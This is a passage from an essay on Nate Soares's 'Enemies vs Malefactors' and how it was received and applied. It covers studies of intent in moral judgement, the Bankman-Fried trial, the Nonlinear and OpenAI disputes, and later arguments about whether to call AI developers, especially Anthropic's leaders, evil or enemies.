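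Later work makes it unlikely that the Yasawan result came only from participants pointing to the middle. In 2019, Rita McNamara and colleagues compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans, and the Yasawans again judged accidental harm more harshly than the others did. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (2020), Curtin, Barrett and colleagues expanded the ten-society data and found that people gave intent less weight where family ties organise more of life. One explanation they offer is that inferring what someone is thinking takes effort, and that this effort is most useful to people who can choose their partners. Effective altruists and rationalists constantly choose whom to work with, fund and live with, often from among near-strangers. If the explanation is right, they would rely heavily on reading intentions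 and suffer most from reading them badly.

Barrett later argued against ranking whole cultures in this way. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, re-examined the 2016 results and found that the effect of intent varied about as much between kinds of offence as between societies. In an archive of ethnographies, 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information punished or demanded compensation for some harms, usually killings, whatever the intent. But most of those societies distinguished accidents from deliberate harm in other cases. Americans similarly expect a business to compensate people it injures by accident, but reserve punitive damages for conduct that outrages them.

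On this view, the weight people give to intent depends partly on the purpose of the judgement. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that people rely mainly on mental states when they judge how wrong an act was. Soares wants communities to ask instead what the person is likely to do next, so his advice is less foreign to Western habits than the commenter suggested.

Soares's approach may also be harder to follow than it sounds. Barrett and Saxe describe village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea that ignore intent for accidents and first offences, when the aim is to restore peace. The village courts send serious or repeat offenders to the formal courts, which require evidence of intent. Soares recommends nearly the reverse. He agreed with Kaufman that a community should talk things through after a first offence, but he would have it stop considering intent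 once there is a pattern.

### Reception on LessWrong

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, which means they featured it and emailed it to subscribers. LessWrong also waits about a year and then asks its users which posts have lasted. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and 408 people voted. *Enemies vs Malefactors* came 34th (listed as 33 because the numbering starts at zero).

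During the voting, Davis recalled telling friends in 2023 that it was odd for people to treat this as a new insight, because it should already have been conventional wisdom on LessWrong. He cited Hoffman's 2017 essay and his own from 2020. Pleased but a little exasperated, he added, "Better late than never!" Someone replied that presenting old ideas in a new way can reach people the earlier versions missed.

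The curation notice gives some support to both of them. Its writer had in some sense known all this for ten years, since first organising communities and running into people who deceived and hurt one another. But the writer had still found it hard to defend those communities against people who didn't look like a threat, and had hesitated to enforce boundaries against people who inspired sympathy.

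## Later use in community disputes and in arguments about AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Sam Bankman-Fried's trial opened in Manhattan in October 2023, seven months after Soares's post. The central question was Bankman-Fried's intent, which Soares had told communities to leave to the courts. Prosecutors brought seven charges, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. To prove fraud, they had to show that he had knowingly taken part in a scheme to get other people's money by deceiving them, and that he intended to defraud them.

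His lawyers argued that he had acted in good faith and made mistakes while running a company that grew too fast. Good faith is a complete defence to fraud, but in New York's federal courts it doesn't cover someone who lies to get money and sincerely expects to pay it back.

Three of Sam Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, told the jury that she prepared seven versions of the firm's balance sheet so he could choose which one to show a lender. She also said he had told her that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into his utilitarianism, and that only doing the most good mattered.

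The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts on 2 November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. He appealed, partly because Kaplan had kept out evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers, and a federal appeals court heard the case in November 2025.

The verdict contradicts the milder of Soares's two initial theories but leaves the harsher one open, because the jury didn't have to consider what Bankman-Fried thought of effective altruists.

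The trial only partly supports Soares's third theory, that people exploit a community while telling themselves it's fine. Ellison's testimony suggests how Bankman-Fried could have justified his conduct to himself. But someone who thinks lying is permissible when it does enough good doesn't need to hide the lie from himself. And if Ellison was right about the balance sheets, Bankman-Fried's private thoughts included a plan to deceive a lender, which is starker than Soares expected. He may have been an enemy to his lenders, in Soares's sense, and only a malefactor to the effective altruists.

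### Nonlinear and OpenAI

LessWrong's list of pages that link to Soares's post includes three comments from the autumn and winter of 2023 about Nonlinear, a small organisation that helps start AI safety projects. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, published complaints from former Nonlinear staff in September, and Nonlinear published a long rebuttal in December. The comments appeared under Pace's post, the rebuttal, and a third piece that criticised how Pace had investigated.

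Under Soares's distinction, a community can act on complaints like these without first deciding whether anyone was cruel or merely thoughtless. The distinction helps less when the two sides disagree about what happened, as they did here. Pace published without waiting the week that Nonlinear had requested to gather evidence. A community that judges people by their record needs to be especially careful to get the record right, because someone wrongly accused can no longer be excused by showing that they meant well.

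The fourth comment appeared under a dialogue about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dialogue was about the episode's effects, specifically whether it had made AI less likely to wipe out humanity.

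The board's accusation also concerned Altman's conduct and offered no theory of his motives, much as Soares would advise. But the board gave the public almost no examples. Employees had to judge an unexplained accusation against a man most of them trusted, and they sided with him.

All four comments date from 2023. The later arguments about AI companies raise the same question without relying on the post.

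### Whether to call AI developers evil

In 2025 Soares published another post, which urged people worried about AI to say what they believe without embarrassment. He thinks companies are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, with very little idea of what they are doing. Geoffrey Miller, who had also replied to the 2023 post, wrote that people should show the same courage in making moral judgements. He wanted people to call those who lead, fund and staff the industry evil, and to ostracise them until they quit and blew the whistle on their employers.

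Miller argued that people who say AI companies are endangering every child on Earth, but won't say a harsh word about the people doing it, sound as if they don't believe it. He reasoned that a parent whose children were threatened would denounce the person responsible and rally the neighbours. He also argued that laws need moral force, because police and soldiers won't act against AI developers unless they think the law is righteous. His precedents included the campaigns against slavery and landmines.

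Several people who agreed about the danger still rejected this. One reader cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. This reader thought it was fine to tell a researcher "the work you're doing is evil" but a mistake to say "you're evil", because the second makes it harder for the researcher to change their mind gradually. Another reader worried about marking someone as rotten and then finding out they weren't, because saying "oops" would not make up for the mistake.

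These readers weren't asking for leniency. The one who worried about being wrong had joined protests outside AI companies and thought it would probably be reasonable for an international body to prosecute nearly everyone working at the big ones. But this reader didn't think most of these employees had bad characters, and preferred to say that they were committing an atrocity. This is close to Soares's distinction between malefactors and enemies, because it allows a severe response without a claim about anyone's character.

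One participant in the thread then brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, as an example of a man who did monstrous things and behaved decently elsewhere. Another quoted a description of "careerism without moral evaluation" and hinted that it fitted AI developers too.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as intended, found this abhorrent. Much of his extended family had died in the Holocaust, and he objected to comparing a man who directed the killing of millions with people whose alleged victims were in a hypothetical future. He said he did the work because he took the risk seriously, and that he would talk to people who disagreed with him but not to people who made Nazi comparisons. He also thought radicals often set back their own causes.

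Eichmann is a poor example of harm without malice. Hannah Arendt, who reported on his trial, saw him as a thoughtless careerist, but later historians have mostly concluded that he was a committed Nazi who pretended in court to be a dull bureaucrat. A participant in the thread pointed this out. If the historians are right, Eichmann was an enemy who hid his malice, and his case shows the risk of accepting people's own accounts of their motives.

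Soares intervened because he thought only some of the discussion was on topic. He thought it was on topic to ask whether someone lacks courage if they privately consider the work evil but avoid saying so out of social discomfort. He called it a tangent to ask whether a person is evil for contributing to a project that will do great harm, when that person wants the same outcomes as you and merely disagrees about the consequences. He wrote that asking "Are people working at AI companies evil?" was sliding into "the controversy attractor". This fits his 2023 advice to treat arguments about malice as recreation.

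The tangent matters more than Soares allowed, because it shows where AI developers differ from the people in his 2023 post. A malefactor leaves a trail of misery that others can inspect. The worst harm that critics expect from AI companies is human extinction, which hasn't happened, so judging a developer by it means relying on a forecast that developers often dispute. One commenter put this more bluntly to Miller, saying that everyone agrees it's bad to hurt children, but people are split on whether AI threatens children.

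Miller replied that leading AI scientists and company heads had themselves signed a statement warning of extinction. Another commenter cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. But people can want to reduce a risk without thinking that everyone who works at an AI company is a villain. The same commenter still opposed stigma, arguing that when you call someone evil, onlookers have to decide which of you is the bad guy, and they usually decide against a small movement.

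One reader took a view very close to that of the 2023 post. This reader thought that most people at AI companies range from ordinary people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled ones, and that the world would be much safer if evil people were the only ones who could end it.

### Enmity, negligence and opposition

A 2026 LessWrong essay, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, argues that talk of enemies is itself dangerous. It distinguishes enmity from conflict, since parties in conflict may still be looking for an arrangement that suits both, while enemies generally aren't. If Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the opposite of everything she wants, she stops looking for a deal, even if one exists. Telling two groups that they hate each other can therefore help make it true, which could be catastrophic when the groups control armies or powerful AI.

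According to the essay, how strongly a remark promotes enmity depends on its audience as well as its content. If someone asks Alice in private whether two leaders hate each other, she can say she isn't sure. If she tells an unconnected colleague that they probably do, she promotes enmity slightly. If she announces it to one of the leaders on social media, she promotes it strongly, even if she believes it. The essay's public example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would throw him away "like used toilet paper" if they could.

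Some replies suggest that the word "enemy" isn't the main problem here, though Soares's practice of keeping it for the few people who deserve it would seem to help. One reply describes a hypothetical group that does harm while sincerely believing it is doing good. The group's victims may need to get angry before they act, and they can stir up that anger by pointing to the group's negligence, without alleging malice or lying. So a movement could follow Soares's advice perfectly and still create all the hostility that Soares fears.

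In another reply, a reader compared the people building superintelligence to a mad scientist experimenting on people without their consent, and wrote that nobody looks for a mutually beneficial arrangement with such a person. When others brought up the researchers' feelings and intentions, the reader answered that someone about to kill you has to be stopped, whether or not they are evil and whether or not they can be talked out of it.

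Others in the thread accepted much of this but disputed its implications. One said that "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate than "mass murderer", since manslaughter is a legal term for condemning a killing without claiming that the killer wanted it. The same person warned that researchers who are called murderers may come to think of themselves as bad people and behave accordingly. Another pointed out that people who believe vaccines will kill them are also sincere, and asked whether those people should treat scientists as enemies. The reader who wanted AI developers stopped called the comparison dishonest, because accomplished scientists worry about AI but don't think vaccines could kill everyone.

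That is a fair difference in the evidence, but people who are wrong about a danger will follow the same rule just as confidently. Another commenter noted that ordinary political decisions, such as moving money from hospitals to research, can lead to thousands of deaths, and that a country depends on letting people argue for such decisions without facing violence. "Stop them whatever their motive" is a reasonable rule for choosing a goal, but it doesn't settle whether to use persuasion, law or force, and motive can affect which of these works.

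Several replies defended naming enemies, arguing that if one side already treats the other as an enemy, the side that doesn't notice will lose. One reader thought Yudkowsky was warning political leaders that AI executives were already working against them. Another worried about honesty, arguing that anyone planning a treaty or a summit needs to know if the heads of two AI companies can't stand each other, and that people who keep quiet about it to avoid promoting enmity will leave the planners with a false picture.

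Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, has argued that nice people lose because they refuse to admit that they have enemies. As an example, he tells readers who want to use nuclear power and carbon markets to slow climate change that Greenpeace is their enemy, because the two sides have lasting, contradictory interests and can expect to work against each other. He doesn't think Greenpeace is stupid or evil, and he thinks most of its supporters are nice.

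Alfour uses "enemy" to mean an opponent. Soares would not call Greenpeace an enemy unless it consciously meant its opponents harm. Alfour also expects to negotiate with enemies and sometimes ally with them, while keeping to the law and his own morals, so his readers might call someone an enemy without ruling out a deal. But listeners hear the ordinary meaning, and "Greenpeace is your enemy" sounds like an accusation however carefully the speaker has defined the word. Davis's critics had made the same objection to the word "intent".

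A reader complained that Alfour had barely supported the claim. Alfour had relied on a 2019 letter to Congress, mainly about fossil fuels, that Greenpeace signed with more than 600 other organisations. The reader agreed that Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but wanted better evidence before anyone declared that a real organisation does more harm than good. Alfour replied that demanding this rigour only for criticism makes a community think too well of everybody. He blamed the same habit for LessWrong's support of three organisations that went on to race towards human-level AI. The reader answered that most people on LessWrong regard that race as a disaster.

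### Anthropic's record and its leaders' beliefs

By late 2026 much of this argument was about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. On 8 September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

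On 19 November, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) accused Anthropic of not behaving sensibly given its own leaders' worldview. The leaders say that superintelligence might destroy humanity, that they can't stop the race, and that they can at least run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is not confident about whether that makes it moral to take part, but he is confident that anyone who does must do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

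This is mainly a judgement of conduct. Accusing the company of failing to live up to its beliefs even assumes that its leaders' stated fears are sincere. Soares comes closer to judging motives when he calls their reasoning an "excuse", asks whether being paid billions changes the morality, and describes the company's communications as "slimy". His example is a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic, and that Coxon almost immediately denied this. A viewer can check whether Amodei answered the question without judging his motives.

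The day before, Soares had joined a wider attack on Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which was timed for the company's stock market listing. The Center for AI Safety also signed the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* makes claims about Anthropic's conduct, such as that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It also makes claims about the company's aims, saying that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and is making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." A company could do this while sincerely believing in the greater good, so the charge is compatible with Soares's idea of a malefactor. But his 2023 advice would not require saying so much about what Anthropic wants.

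Amodei had explained Anthropic's position in October, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt the company, including its enormous purchases of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its dropping of a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. Amodei answered that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards for everyone. He thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

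Amodei called four of the nine items ordinary business, accepted that Anthropic could have handled three better, and defended the other two, including the dropped promise, as necessary for flexibility. He then gave his own list, which included support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky, as well as strict safeguards against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He said all of these had cost the company money and far outweighed Calvin's list. He acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, though he suspects other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

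Both men argued from a record, as Soares had recommended in 2023, but they disagreed because they chose different items and weighed them differently. Amodei's claim that the good items outweigh the bad ones also risks repeating the mistake Soares admitted making about Bankman-Fried, when he let large donations offset reports of betrayal. Adding everything up makes sense for judging whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it, but someone deciding whether to rely on its next safety promise should look at which earlier promises it kept. Its refusal to sell to Chinese companies is little evidence of that.
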